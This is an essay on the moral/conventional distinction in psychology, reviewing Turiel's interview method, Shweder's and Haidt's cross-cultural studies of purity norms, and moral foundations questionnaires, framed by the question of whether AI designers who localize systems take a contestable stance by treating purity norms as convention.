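# Whether AI designers impose a Western morality by treating purity norms as convention

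## The moral/conventional distinction and the charge of parochialism

In a study published in 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues asked people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in a middle-class neighborhood in Chicago about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Bhubaneswar residents considered this seriously wrong. As the psychologist Jonathan Haidt recounts in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the Chicago residents thought that a widow may eat what she likes and that a country that restricts her diet is wrong to do so.

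This disagreement about fish rests on another about what kind of rule the widow breaks. The moral/conventional distinction separates rules that people take to hold everywhere, whatever anyone in charge says, from rules that they take to be local arrangements. The rule against hitting is a standard example of the first kind, and a school dress code of the second. Elliot Turiel, an American developmental psychologist, devised an interview test for the distinction in the 1970s. He also proposed that moral rules all deal with harm, justice or rights. Shweder and Haidt reply that this describes the morality of secular Western people, and that it dismisses as mere custom the rules about food, sex and sacred things that much of the world considers moral. Their complaint now applies to AI companies too, because a company that offers a system in many countries has to decide which norms the system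 will keep everywhere and which it will adapt to each place.

### Turiel's break with Piaget and Kohlberg

Turiel was arguing against the tradition of his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, and of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to understand rules. Both believed that young children have a single notion of wrongness. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they thought small children equate morality with obedience to rules that adults impose. On Kohlberg's account, a child between about two and a half and six thinks an act is wrong because someone is likely to punish it. Children then come to respect the conventions of their group, which is a stage on the way to morality, and only some people go on to judge those conventions by principles of justice.

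Turiel thought that morality and convention were different subjects, and that even small children reason about them differently. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) also contrasted this idea with the older view of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had defined morality as respect for society and its rules. If Durkheim was right, there was no real distinction between morality and convention.

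Kohlberg gave children dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasons they gave. Haidt points out that this method favors older children because they express themselves better, so it is a poor way to find out when a moral concept first appears. Turiel instead told children very short stories and asked them a few yes-or-no questions.

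### The task, question by question

The interviewer tells the child stories about someone who breaks a rule, such as by hitting another child or coming to school in pajamas, and asks whether each act was wrong. Most children say yes to both, so this first question does not yet distinguish the two cases.

The interviewer then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher said it was. Children typically say that it would be for wearing pajamas but not for hitting. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, quote a five-year-old boy who denied that a principal or teacher could make hitting all right, because "that is like making other people unhappy." A judgment is authority independent if the person holds that the act stays wrong even if the relevant authority permits it.

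Researchers also ask children whether the act would be wrong in another school or country that has no rule about it. Again, the typical child excuses the pajamas and condemns the hitting. This question tests for generalizability, the view that an act is also wrong in other places and at other times.

Turiel adapted both tests from philosophers. Alan Gewirth had argued that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to their own wishes or to an institution's practices. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments must be universalizable, meaning that a moral rule may not name particular people or things. Turiel changed Hare's requirement into the question of whether a rule applies in other places and times.

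Finally, the interviewer asks why the act was wrong. Children talk about pain or unfairness when explaining why hitting is wrong, but for pajamas they mention the rule, other people's expectations, classroom disorder or possible punishment.

Researchers score only the answers given before the "why" question. They record a moral judgment if a person thinks an act is wrong even where an authority permits it, and wrong in other places too. They record a conventional judgment if the person thinks the act is wrong but that an authority could permit it and other places may do otherwise. Some people give mixed answers, saying for instance that no authority may lift a rule but that the rule binds only some people. Researchers use the answers to "why" separately, to learn what moral judgments are about.

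A convention, in Turiel's sense, is a local rule that serves social coordination and that people or their leaders may change. It need not be trivial. Nucci and Turiel followed the sociologist Max Weber, who described conventions as binding on a group's members and backed by their disapproval. They gave the example of a preschool teacher who lost her temper with a boy for drawing where he should not. Because people punish breaches of moral rules and conventions alike, Turiel's school does not count a wish to see someone punished as a sign of moral judgment.

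### What the schoolyard studies found

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel and other researchers ran the interview many times, using hitting, stealing and destroying property as moral violations, and acts such as chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name as conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Piaget and Kohlberg. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday, often earlier. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, a review of research on what children learn from stories, reports that more than 100 studies show preschoolers making genuine moral judgments.

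The pattern is less regular at the youngest ages. *No Fair!*, a recent study of how children judge unequal sharing, found that about 70 percent of four-year-olds said a moral breach would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, while about 64 percent said the same of a conventional breach, a difference that was not statistically reliable. This is evidence against a sharp distinction at age four on the question of authority, but it does not change the larger body of findings from older children and adults.

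Turiel also needed to explain where the distinction comes from if adults do not simply teach it. Nucci and Turiel went to preschools in the Santa Cruz area of California to observe how people responded when children misbehaved. Their first results, from four schools, cover 98 incidents, 48 moral and 50 conventional. A child responded in 82.5 percent of the moral incidents, almost always the victim, who often cried, shouted or hit back. In all but four of the conventional incidents, only an adult responded, usually with a command or a request to behave properly. Adults reacted with about the same intensity to both kinds of breach, so a child could hardly have learned the difference from how cross the teacher was. The sample was small and the study reported only descriptive statistics, but the observations fit Turiel's account, in which a child learns that hitting is wrong by seeing what it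 does to the other child.

### Form and content

This work involves two separate claims, and the dispute with Shweder and Haidt is almost entirely about one of them. Authority independence and generalizability are formal tests of how a person holds a rule, and they do not limit what the rule can be about. Someone who thinks eating pork is wrong in every country, whatever the clergy permit, passes both tests as easily as someone who thinks the same of hitting.

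The other claim, about content, is that a rule is moral only if it concerns harm, justice or rights. Below, "the harm-and-rights criterion" refers to this claim. In his 1983 book, Turiel defined the moral domain, the set of matters that count as moral, as "prescriptive judgments of justice, rights and welfare" that bear on how people should treat one another.

Turiel expected the rules that pass the formal tests to be the rules about harm, justice and rights. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) explains why while criticizing him. On his account, harm is intrinsic to hitting. It hurts the victim whatever the teacher says and whatever school it happens in, so a child who sees the harm will conclude that permission changes nothing. Blue jeans upset people only in a school that requires a uniform, so without that requirement there is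 nothing to object to. Evidence could show Turiel's expectation to be false.

The proposed link between a moral rule's form and its content would fail if people held some rule to be authority independent and generalizable without seeing any harm, injustice or violated right in breaking it. Turiel and two colleagues found something like this in 1991, when they interviewed American high school and college students about incest. A substantial number of the students said it was wrong, even in other countries and whatever the law might be. Yet they typically explained the wrongness by what is natural, by religious order or by custom, and seldom by harm. These judgments passed the formal tests for being moral, but the researchers kept the word "moral" for the standard cases of harm and unfairness and used other terms for judgments like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as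 a choice of terminology, which is in tension with an earlier statement, co-signed by Turiel, that researchers discover the meaning of morality and do not stipulate it. The episode matters for the charge of parochialism because it shows that Turiel classified a rule by its content when form and content conflicted.

### Purity norms and the charge of parochialism

People hold strong rules against many acts that have no obvious victim, including incest. A purity norm, or sanctity norm, is a rule about sex, diet, the body or sacred things that people defend by appeal to purity, sanctity or divine order. Haidt was struck by how much of the Hebrew Bible consists of rules about food, menstruation, sex, skin and the handling of corpses. The rule that a Hindu widow may not eat fish also looks like a purity norm, although her neighbors' beliefs about what the fish will lead her to do complicate the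 case.

Purity norms make sense within an outlook that Shweder calls the ethic of divinity. As Haidt and Graham (2007) explain in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, people with this outlook believe that the moral world consists of souls housed in bodies, and that each soul is a part of God or a gift from God. They see the body as a temple, so a person is not free to do whatever he or she likes with it. Shweder contrasts this with an ethic of autonomy, which protects individuals and their choices, and an ethic of community, which protects families, institutions and the roles within them. Turiel's moral domain corresponds closely to the ethic of autonomy alone.

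From the start, Turiel's school classed much of the rest as convention. Nucci and Turiel's 1976 paper lists sex roles, "sexual mores" and religious regulation as conventions, alongside manners and dress codes. Haidt and Jesse Graham are two founders of moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions rest on five psychological systems, one of which responds to purity and sanctity. They trace the earlier classification to the assumption, shared by nearly all moral psychologists of the period, that morality exists to protect individuals. On that assumption, a practice that protected nobody could be a convention at best. They add that most of the leading figures worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Berkeley, California, two of the most liberal communities in the United States.

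Haidt goes further in *The Righteous Mind*, where he calls the distinction itself a "cultural artifact." He argues that people in societies that put individuals first expect a justification for any rule that limits personal freedom, and the accepted justification is protecting someone from harm. Rules that don't do this seem to them like mere conventions. People in societies that put the group first don't demand that justification, so they have much less use for the distinction.

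Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) gave the critics a term for their suspicion in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, which coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They cited the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's finding that 96 percent of the subjects in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. They judged these subjects unusual in moral reasoning, among other areas. A review of 27 countries had found Kohlberg's highest level, reasoning from abstract principles of justice, in every Western urban sample but in no small-scale society. They concluded that secular, well-off Westerners rely on a "peculiarly narrow" range of moral concerns, namely justice, individual rights and the avoidance of harm.

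"Western" is a loose label for the people the critics have in mind. Haidt and Graham think that religious conservatives in the United States also moralize purity, and that the narrower morality, which leaves purity out, belongs mainly to liberals. The charge of parochialism is that psychologists from one educated, secular part of the West assumed that everyone shared their own view of what counts as a moral matter.

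### The argument against AI designers

Shweder and Haidt aimed this charge at other psychologists. Turned on the people who design AI systems, it becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people hold purity norms as moral rules.
2. By the harm-and-rights criterion, purity norms are conventions.
3. To classify purity norms as conventions is to deny what their adherents believe about them.
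4. AI designers use the harm-and-rights criterion when they decide which norms are fixed and which may vary by place.
5. So AI designers take a contestable moral stance.

The fourth premise concerns localization, the practice of adapting an AI system's behavior to a country's language, law or customs. Designers can treat a purity norm as a convention in two ways, and each is open to an objection based on one of Turiel's formal tests. They can let the norm vary by place, so that the system respects it in Bhubaneswar and ignores it in Chicago. A believer who thinks the norm generalizable will object that location is irrelevant. Designers can also override the norm everywhere by company policy. Someone who thinks the norm is independent of authority will then ask what authority the company has to lift it.

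The first premise uses "moral" in its descriptive sense, for what people treat as a moral matter, rather than in its normative sense, for what truly is one. People can treat a rule as moral and be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Turiel's school and some of its critics occasionally show that a judgment is a moral one and then write as if it were true. The conclusion is only that the stance is contestable, meaning that reasonable people can dispute it, and the stance may still be right.

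## Studies finding that many people treat purity rules as moral

Researchers have tested the argument's first premise, that many people hold purity norms as moral rules. Some have used versions of Turiel's interview to ask people in India, Brazil, the United States, Mongolia and China about purity cases. Others have used questionnaires to measure how much purity matters to a person's sense of right and wrong. The premise is well supported on the whole, but several of the best-known results are weaker evidence about purity in particular than their reputation suggests.

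### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller wrote 39 cases, including the widow who eats fish, for their study *Culture and Moral Development* (1987). They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen in Bhubaneswar and Chicago. In Bhubaneswar, they spoke to Brahman and "Untouchable" families, from opposite ends of the caste system, who lived around a medieval temple. In Chicago, they spoke to Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, near the university.

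The cases dealt with food, dress, forms of address, sleeping arrangements, incest, funeral rites and wife beating, among other things. In one, a man kicks a dog that is asleep on the road. In another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and followed up with questions modeled on Turiel's. They also asked whether anyone should stop or punish a person who did it, a question that later drew heavy criticism.

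Indians and Americans agreed that kicking the dog was morally wrong, but they disagreed about the son. The Americans saw nothing wrong with his haircut or his meal, while the Indians considered this a serious offense and gave answers that the researchers scored as moral. Every Indian group, high caste or low, treated many practices concerning food, clothing and sex roles as universal obligations, while the Americans treated some of them as conventions. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar had little or no use for the idea of a convention, because they regarded the social order itself as a moral order.

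Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indians believed these acts to be harmful, which is more relevant to why they moralized the acts than to whether they did. They also objected to Shweder's method, because his interviews had drawn few conventional judgments from Americans while their own had repeatedly drawn many. If his questions made conventional answers hard to give, that might partly explain why he found almost none in Bhubaneswar. This possibility weakens the claim that people there lacked the idea of convention. It weakens the comparison with Chicago less, since the Chicago families answered the same questions and drew the line between morality and convention in a different place.

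Shweder worked out his three ethics after this study. Each rests on a different idea of a person. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences; in the ethic of community, the holder of an office or role; and in the ethic of divinity, a spiritual being who tries to avoid pollution. Shweder thought that cultures draw on all three to different degrees, and the Indians he interviewed moved easily among them. On this account, a Hindu who objects to a widow eating fish may also care a great deal about harm and rights.

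### Harmless acts in three cities

Haidt and colleagues designed their 1993 study to meet both of Turiel's complaints. They wrote stories about acts that would offend people without hurting anyone, and they asked each person whether anyone was hurt instead of assuming the answer. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in Brazil's prosperous and largely European south, and in Recife in its poorer northeast. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were all university students. The low-status adults were passersby outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, members of a night-school class in Recife, and maids, gardeners and other manual workers in Porto Alegre.

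In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In the most notorious, which only the adults heard, a man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. The other two are about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in a hiding place and a son who breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave. All of these acts happen in private. Turiel had pointed out that a public act such as burning a flag upsets onlookers, so people who care only about harm could still condemn it. For comparison, the interviewers also told stories like the ones Turiel usually used, including one in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and another in which a boy ignores his school's uniform rule.

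After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was, why, whether anyone was hurt, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. The two questions that mattered most for the results came from the same interview. In one, the interviewer asked whether anyone should stop or punish the actor. In the other, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. This second question is a version of Turiel's test for generalizability. A participant who accepts both customs treats the rule as a convention.

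Most people saw the acts as harmless to others. The adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13 percent of their answers. If harm to the actor also counts, such as food poisoning or later guilt, the figure rises to 38 percent. The secret kiss was the only story in which a majority of adults saw harm. How much harm the adults saw did not differ significantly by city or class, so differing beliefs about harm could not easily explain differing moral judgments.

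Those judgments differed widely. The table gives the percentage of answers in which people said the custom would be bad even in a foreign country, averaged over the offensive stories.

| City | Poorer adults | University students | Poorer children | Richer children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70 | 26 | 93 | 82 |
| Porto Alegre | 64 | 29 | 86 | 58 |
| Philadelphia | 63 | 14 | 72 | 25 |

In Recife, Porto Alegre and Philadelphia alike, 87 percent of the poorer adults said sex with a chicken would be wrong even where it was the custom. Among students, 43 percent said so in Recife, 57 percent in Porto Alegre and 23 percent in Philadelphia. About 60 percent of the poorer adults in each city said the same of eating the dog, compared with 7 percent of the Philadelphia students.

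Haidt and colleagues then kept only the answers in which a person had said both that nobody was hurt and that seeing the act would bother them. Poorer adults' judgments were still more often generalizable than students', by 76 to 33 percent in Recife and 60 to 10 percent in Philadelphia. This is the most important result in the study, because the researchers did not have to guess what people believed about harm.

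The researchers also compared how well people's answers about harm and about being bothered matched these judgments. Among the three groups of students and the richer Philadelphia children, the answers about harm matched better, at 66 percent versus 55 percent. In the seven groups that moralized the most, the answers about being bothered matched better, at 70 percent versus 56 percent.

The study is weaker evidence about purity than about offensive acts in general. The stories of the flag and the broken promise are about respect, and people seldom gave the reasons that define a purity norm even for the disgusting stories. The researchers sorted people's explanations by Shweder's three ethics, counting any mention of disgust, beastliness, human dignity, natural order or sin as divinity. Such reasons made up 12 percent of adults' explanations and 5 percent of children's, and they were rare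 outside the chicken story. The poorer adults appealed to duty, respect and authority about 30 percent of the time. Some merely restated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." A person might well object to eating a pet because they feel loyal to the animal. The chicken story is the best evidence here that people moralize purity, because it was the only story for which divinity reasons were the most common.

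The Brazilians also distinguished less sharply between morality and convention. Among the poorer children in Recife, 87 percent thought it bad anywhere to ignore a school's uniform rule, and 80 percent thought the same of eating with one's hands. The difference between these judgments and their judgments of pushing a boy off a swing was not statistically reliable, even though the researchers had coached all the children beforehand with examples of foreign customs that are fine. This result supports Haidt's later claim that the distinction is a cultural artifact. It also makes it less remarkable for a purity norm to pass the test for generalizability in Recife, since table manners passed it too.

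### Class, country and the label "WEIRD"

The size of the class gap surprised the researchers. University students in Philadelphia answered more like university students in Brazil than like poorer people near their own campus. Across the three cities, poorer adults gave generalizable judgments about 66 percent of the time on average, and students 23 percent. City averages differed much less, from about 48 percent in Recife to 39 percent in Philadelphia. Among adults, the difference between cities was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded answers that mentioned harm or expressed no offense.

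At least among children aged ten to twelve, place clearly matters as well as class, although the finding is often described as if class mattered more for everyone. Averaging the two classes, children in Recife gave generalizable judgments 88 percent of the time and children in Philadelphia 49 percent. That gap is wider than the one between poorer and richer children, who averaged 84 and 55 percent. Recife's children were also far more likely than the other children to favor stopping or punishing the actor.

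Even so, the results fit badly with the common use of "WEIRD" to contrast Western countries with the rest of the world. Poorer Philadelphians live in a Western, industrialized, rich and democratic country, yet they moralized the offensive stories about as often as poorer people in Porto Alegre. Among adults, education and wealth seem to explain most of the difference, but the study cannot separate the two because its richer adults were all students. Students may also be a special case, and Haidt and colleagues mention some evidence that people's morality broadens again after they leave a liberal university.

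Race and religion complicate the comparison within Philadelphia, where all the poorer participants were Black and most were Baptist, while the students were White and evenly divided among Jews, Protestants and Catholics. But neither race nor denomination can be the whole explanation, because in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were White and almost all were Catholic, the poorer adults still gave generalizable judgments more than twice as often as the students.

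If treating purity norms as convention is parochial, it therefore reflects the outlook of an educated class more than that of the West. That class has members in Recife as well as in Philadelphia, so a company that localized its AI by honoring purity norms in Brazil and dropping them in the United States would misjudge many people in both countries.

### The objection to the punishment question

Shweder and Haidt counted a wish to stop or punish someone as a sign of moral judgment, but Turiel's school does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's main collaborators, writing with two colleagues that all rule violations are "by definition, unacceptable, wrong, and punishable."

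Asking whether someone should be stopped or punished is a poor way to tell a moral rule from a convention that people enforce, as Haidt's own figures show. Sixty percent of the adults wanted someone to stop or punish the boy without a uniform, but only 17 percent thought the custom of ignoring uniforms would be bad everywhere. Haidt borrowed the question from earlier research on India and the United States because it was a good way to learn whether people considered an act the actor's own business.

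The objection does not apply to the figures in the table above, which come only from the question about foreign customs. Turiel's school accepts generalizability as a test. A more serious gap is that Haidt never asked about authority. Someone might think that eating dogs is a bad custom in every country and still accept that some authority could permit it. According to the encyclopedia, it is therefore doubtful that either Haidt's questions or Shweder's fairly tested Turiel's theory.

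Researchers close to Turiel ran studies in many cultures and religious groups using both proper questions, and the results confirmed his predictions. But they did not ask people whether they saw any harm, and they mostly used mild schoolyard cases suitable for children. We can therefore learn little from these studies about how people outside the West would judge the man with the chicken. For a long time, the researchers on the other side used more suitable stories but without the proper questions.

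### Mongolia and China

Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, combined the two. They analyzed questionnaires from 266 students in Ulan Bator, the capital of Mongolia. Each student read two short stories of a single type. In one of the purity stories, a man eats his dead dog, alone. In the other, a man with a stomachache relieves himself in an empty Buddhist temple.

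Students who called an act wrong were then asked whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted and respected said it was not, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought it was fine. Only those who said yes to both counted as making a moral judgment. All the students also said whether the act hurt anyone, physically or psychologically, and whether it was unfair to anyone. The authority question differs slightly from Turiel's because it concerns an authority's opinion rather than permission, but it is much closer to his than a question about punishment would be.

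Of the 47 students who read the purity stories, 25 made a moral judgment about eating the dog and 29 about the temple. These were university students in a capital city, the sort of people who had been most permissive in Haidt's study. Across all the stories, religious and nonreligious students were equally likely to make moral judgments, which suggests that these judgments do not depend on active faith.

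This is better evidence for the first premise than anything in the earlier studies. The premise requires only that people treat purity norms as independent of authority and generalizable, and about half or more of these students did.

The study is less decisive on whether participants saw the acts as harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants morally judged many acts they called harmless. In the purity stories, however, only a minority of the students who moralized the act and answered the later questions saw no harm in it: 9 of 23 for eating the dog and 6 of 28 for the temple story. Most of those who saw no harm still thought the act was unfair to somebody. Only three students in each story saw neither harm nor unfairness.

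Other stories gave clearer cases of harmless wrongs. Of 30 students who moralized using a Mongolian flag to clean a toilet, 18 saw no harm in it, though some of them seem to have misread the question about other countries and imagined a Mongolian using the Mongolian flag abroad. Of 17 who moralized a schoolgirl's eating noodles with her hands, 13 saw neither harm nor unfairness. How one eats noodles is a textbook example of a convention, but Berniūnas and colleagues suggest that the students may have found the act indecent and disgusting. Overall, students did not moralize the purity stories significantly more often than the stories about breaches of convention. The researchers concluded that Haidt was right about the wide range of acts that people moralize, but they suspected that a sense of unfairness explained much of this moralizing.

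*Beyond the Moral Domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika, 2019) took a similar approach in China. Its 566 participants, most of them students and 84 percent women, came from Liaoning University in the northeastern city of Shenyang. Each read three stories of one type. The researchers recorded a "strong normative conviction" if a person thought an act was wrong, would stay wrong even if society and people they respected thought otherwise, and was also wrong in other countries.

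Results varied widely across the purity stories. Eighty-two percent of the students had a strong conviction about a chef who starts cooking without washing his hands after using the toilet, but only 5 percent had one about a woman in revealing clothes. Thirty-three percent had a strong conviction about the third story, but the paper is inconsistent about what that story was. The table of results refers to an old man's chopsticks, while the appendix describes a man eating his dead pet dog. The chef is a weak example of a purity violation because he could make his guests ill, and the students rated his act as fairly harmful.

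Eighty-seven percent of the students had a strong conviction about spitting at a bus stop, a higher share than for most of these acts. The share was 72 percent for copying answers in an exam and 58 percent for a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. The researchers had included spitting as an example of behavior that is not *wenming*, meaning civilized or cultured. Across all the stories, how uncultured the students considered an act best predicted a strong conviction, followed by how much harm they saw in it. How disgusting they considered it did not reliably predict a strong conviction once the researchers accounted for the other ratings.

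This study shows less about harmless wrongs than the Mongolian one, because the students rated harm on a seven-point scale and the researchers did not separate those who saw none. It does show that educated Chinese people treat some breaches of manners in the way Turiel thought people treat only moral wrongs. It also shows that a list of purity violations drawn up with Americans can leave out what matters to people in Shenyang. The researchers took their standard stories from a set that other psychologists had tested only in the United States.

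The word "moral" complicates these studies. The usual Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*. Berniūnas and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Emma Buchtel and others in which Chinese people applied this term more readily to spitting in the street than to killing. When later researchers asked for examples of immoral and of uncultured behavior, the two lists were very similar among Chinese participants but not among Americans. Someone who does not separate morality from civility cannot easily say which of the two a purity norm belongs to. The researchers therefore left the word out and asked the formal questions, which can still show whether that person thinks the norm depends on authority or place.

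*Moralization East and West* later compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants. The Chinese moralized the types of act on Haidt's list only slightly more than the others did. They differed most over uncultured behavior, which they moralized strongly and the others did not. Purity was quite important in all three groups. Together with Haidt's results, this makes it hard to maintain that purity is a moral concern in the East but not in the West.

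### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaires

Interviews about particular acts are slow, and their results depend heavily on the acts chosen. Haidt and his collaborators later turned to questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. The theory originally listed five foundations, each pairing a good with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Its proponents hold that these concerns have roots in human evolution and appear in every culture, but that cultures and political camps build on them to different degrees.

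Sanctity, which the questionnaires call purity, is closely tied to disgust. In their 1993 paper, Haidt and colleagues had already drawn on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who surveyed anthropologists' writing on food and concluded that in many cultures disgust protects the soul's purity. The foundation is meant to cover both people's revulsion at certain food or sex and their reverence for a sacred place.

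Jesse Graham and others published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. In the first part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, including whether someone did something disgusting and whether God would approve. In the second, they rate their agreement with statements such as that chastity is an important virtue, or that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. A person's purity score is the average of their answers to the six purity items.

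In *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire with a second one, the MFQ-2, based on data from 25 populations. They found that the old fairness foundation combined two separate concerns, equality (the belief that people should get the same) and proportionality (the belief that people should get what they deserve). The new questionnaire therefore has six scales, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It has no scale for liberty, which Haidt had proposed as a further foundation in *The Righteous Mind*.

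People taking the MFQ-2 rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions. The purity statements concern chastity and virginity, the body as a temple, foul language, unusual sexual tastes and natural medicines. These topics are varied, and some psychologists doubt that purity is a single thing. *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* reports that people typically judged purity violations unrelated to health to be at most slightly immoral.

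Atari and colleagues developed the new scales by reviewing the literature and writing a pool of candidate statements, then giving people these statements and the old questionnaire. In a later study, they tested the finished version on 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the new scores correlated strongly with the old ones and better predicted related traits such as disgust sensitivity. Adding them increased the variation that the researchers could explain in such traits by an average of 13.7 percent. People's scores on the foundations also differed with their religious affiliation and the strength of their religious belief.

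### Whether a score means the same everywhere

Translating the same statements is not enough to make purity scores comparable between countries. If praising chastity is a routine courtesy in one country and a political statement in another, two people who care equally about purity could give different answers. The gap between their countries' averages would then partly reflect how the statement sounds in each country. To check for this problem, psychologists test for measurement invariance. They test whether the statements group together in the same way in each population, and then whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers.

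Berniūnas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, who tested the first questionnaire in 27 countries and did not recover the five foundations across them. They also cite an attempt to validate it in China, where the concrete statements represented their foundations less well. They suspect that the items are culturally biased, and recommend that researchers draw examples from the population they study.

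Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached a more favorable result using a short form of the questionnaire and data from 30 societies. They found that the statements grouped into the five foundations both in WEIRD countries and elsewhere. This supports the claim that purity is distinct from the other four concerns in many places. It is not enough on its own to rank countries by purity, because the statements can fall into the same five groups everywhere even if people agree with them more strongly in one language than in another. A country's low average could mean that people there care little about purity, or that they care about forms of it that the questionnaire leaves out, as the Chinese students cared about spitting.

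### What a score shows and what an interview shows

Even a perfectly comparable purity score would not measure what Turiel's moral/conventional task measures. Someone who strongly agrees that chastity is a virtue may think of it as an ideal for herself, or as a duty of her own faith. Her agreement doesn't show whether she thinks it binds people in other countries or whether a religious leader could waive it. Researchers using the moral/conventional task ask about these things directly, so their results, unlike a high purity score, can show that a person holds a rule in the way the first premise requires.

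The task does not measure how large a part purity plays in someone's moral outlook, or whether it matters more to them than fairness or loyalty. A student in Ulan Bator could believe that defiling a temple is wrong everywhere and hardly ever think about purity otherwise. The questionnaires are better suited to measuring this because people rate several concerns on the same scale. They are also easier to give to many people, while the evidence from Mongolia about purity comes from 47 students and two stories.

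Interviews are more useful than a country's purity score for deciding whether a purity norm may vary by place. People in a country with a high score might be content for foreigners to live by other rules, while a minority in a low-scoring country might think that no country may permit what they consider a desecration.

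## Whether purity rules are at bottom rules about harm

The argument's second premise is that purity norms count as conventions by the harm-and-rights criterion. This assumes that breaking them doesn't hurt or wrong anyone, which many people who keep these norms would deny. The premise therefore depends on whose view of harm the criterion uses. Perceived harm is harm that the person judging believes an act causes, including harm to souls, spirits or the social order. If perceived harm counts, many purity norms could be moral rules even by Turiel's definition.

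### The widow's fish as a disagreement about facts

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig argued in their 1987 reply to Shweder that purity rules can rest on beliefs about harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed to what people in Bhubaneswar believed would happen next in the stories. People there thought fish was a "hot" food that stirs sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. They also believed that if a son ate chicken the day after his father's death, his father's soul would not receive salvation. Shweder himself had reported the belief about chicken in an earlier paper.

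On this account, people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar agree that it is wrong to hurt one's husband or father, but disagree about whether a meal can hurt him. The Indians condemned more acts because they thought more acts were harmful, not because they had a broader idea of morality.

Haidt (1992), in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, considered this an important criticism. He cited the psychologist Karl Duncker, who demanded in 1939 that researchers comparing acts across cultures choose acts with the same underlying meaning. Shweder's stories did not meet this requirement. An American sees the widow having dinner, while her neighbors see her insulting her husband. Americans presumably also think it wrong to insult one's husband, so the two groups could still share a morality centered on harm.

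The beliefs Turiel relied on are not far-fetched. Quartz's *The unsung architects of Bengali cuisine are generations of dutiful widows* says that the writer's great-grandmother, a high-caste Hindu in Bengal, gave up onions, garlic and red lentils after her husband died because people thought these foods aroused sexual desire. She also gave up meat and fish, and wore white for the rest of her life. But the article describes the whole regimen as penance for her husband's death. Penance is a different reason from preventing harm, though a widow could have both.

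The people Shweder interviewed gave mixed reasons too. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, by Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, reports that the Brahmans justified their judgments by saying that the acts polluted the soul and defiled the body. Turiel could reply that a polluted soul is a damaged soul, so this is still talk of harm. Shweder could answer that pollution is bad in itself, whether or not anyone suffers from it. The interviews cannot settle this, because Shweder did not ask people whether they thought anyone was hurt. But Turiel's reply could be tested, since if it is right, a resident who stopped believing that fish arouses widows, or that spirits take offense, should stop condemning the meal.

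Generalizing about what "the Indians" believed is also risky. Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, argues that people with little power in a society often see its customs differently from those with more. Wainryb and Turiel studied the Druze in Israel, a traditional community in which husbands and fathers have authority over wives and daughters. Most of the girls and women said that the men's demands were unfair. They also said that a husband might divorce, throw out or hurt a wife who disobeyed. A widow in Bhubaneswar might likewise avoid fish because she fears her in-laws, whatever she believes about spirits. Her reason would then concern harm from the people who enforce the rule.

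The reply from differing beliefs explains the two most famous cases well. It shows that an outsider cannot tell from the forbidden act alone whether a purity norm is about harm, but it doesn't show that every purity norm rests on a belief about harm.

### Incest and reasons that leave out harm

The reply works best when the people who condemn an act hold some belief about its effects that others lack. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb found cases like this in the United States as well. For *Judging social issues* (1991), they asked high school and college students about killing and rape, which the researchers considered clear moral cases, and about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, which they did not. Many students who condemned abortion cited harm to the unborn child, and many who condemned pornography thought it caused harm. These students disagreed with their classmates about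 who gets hurt, much as people in Bhubaneswar disagreed with people in Chicago.

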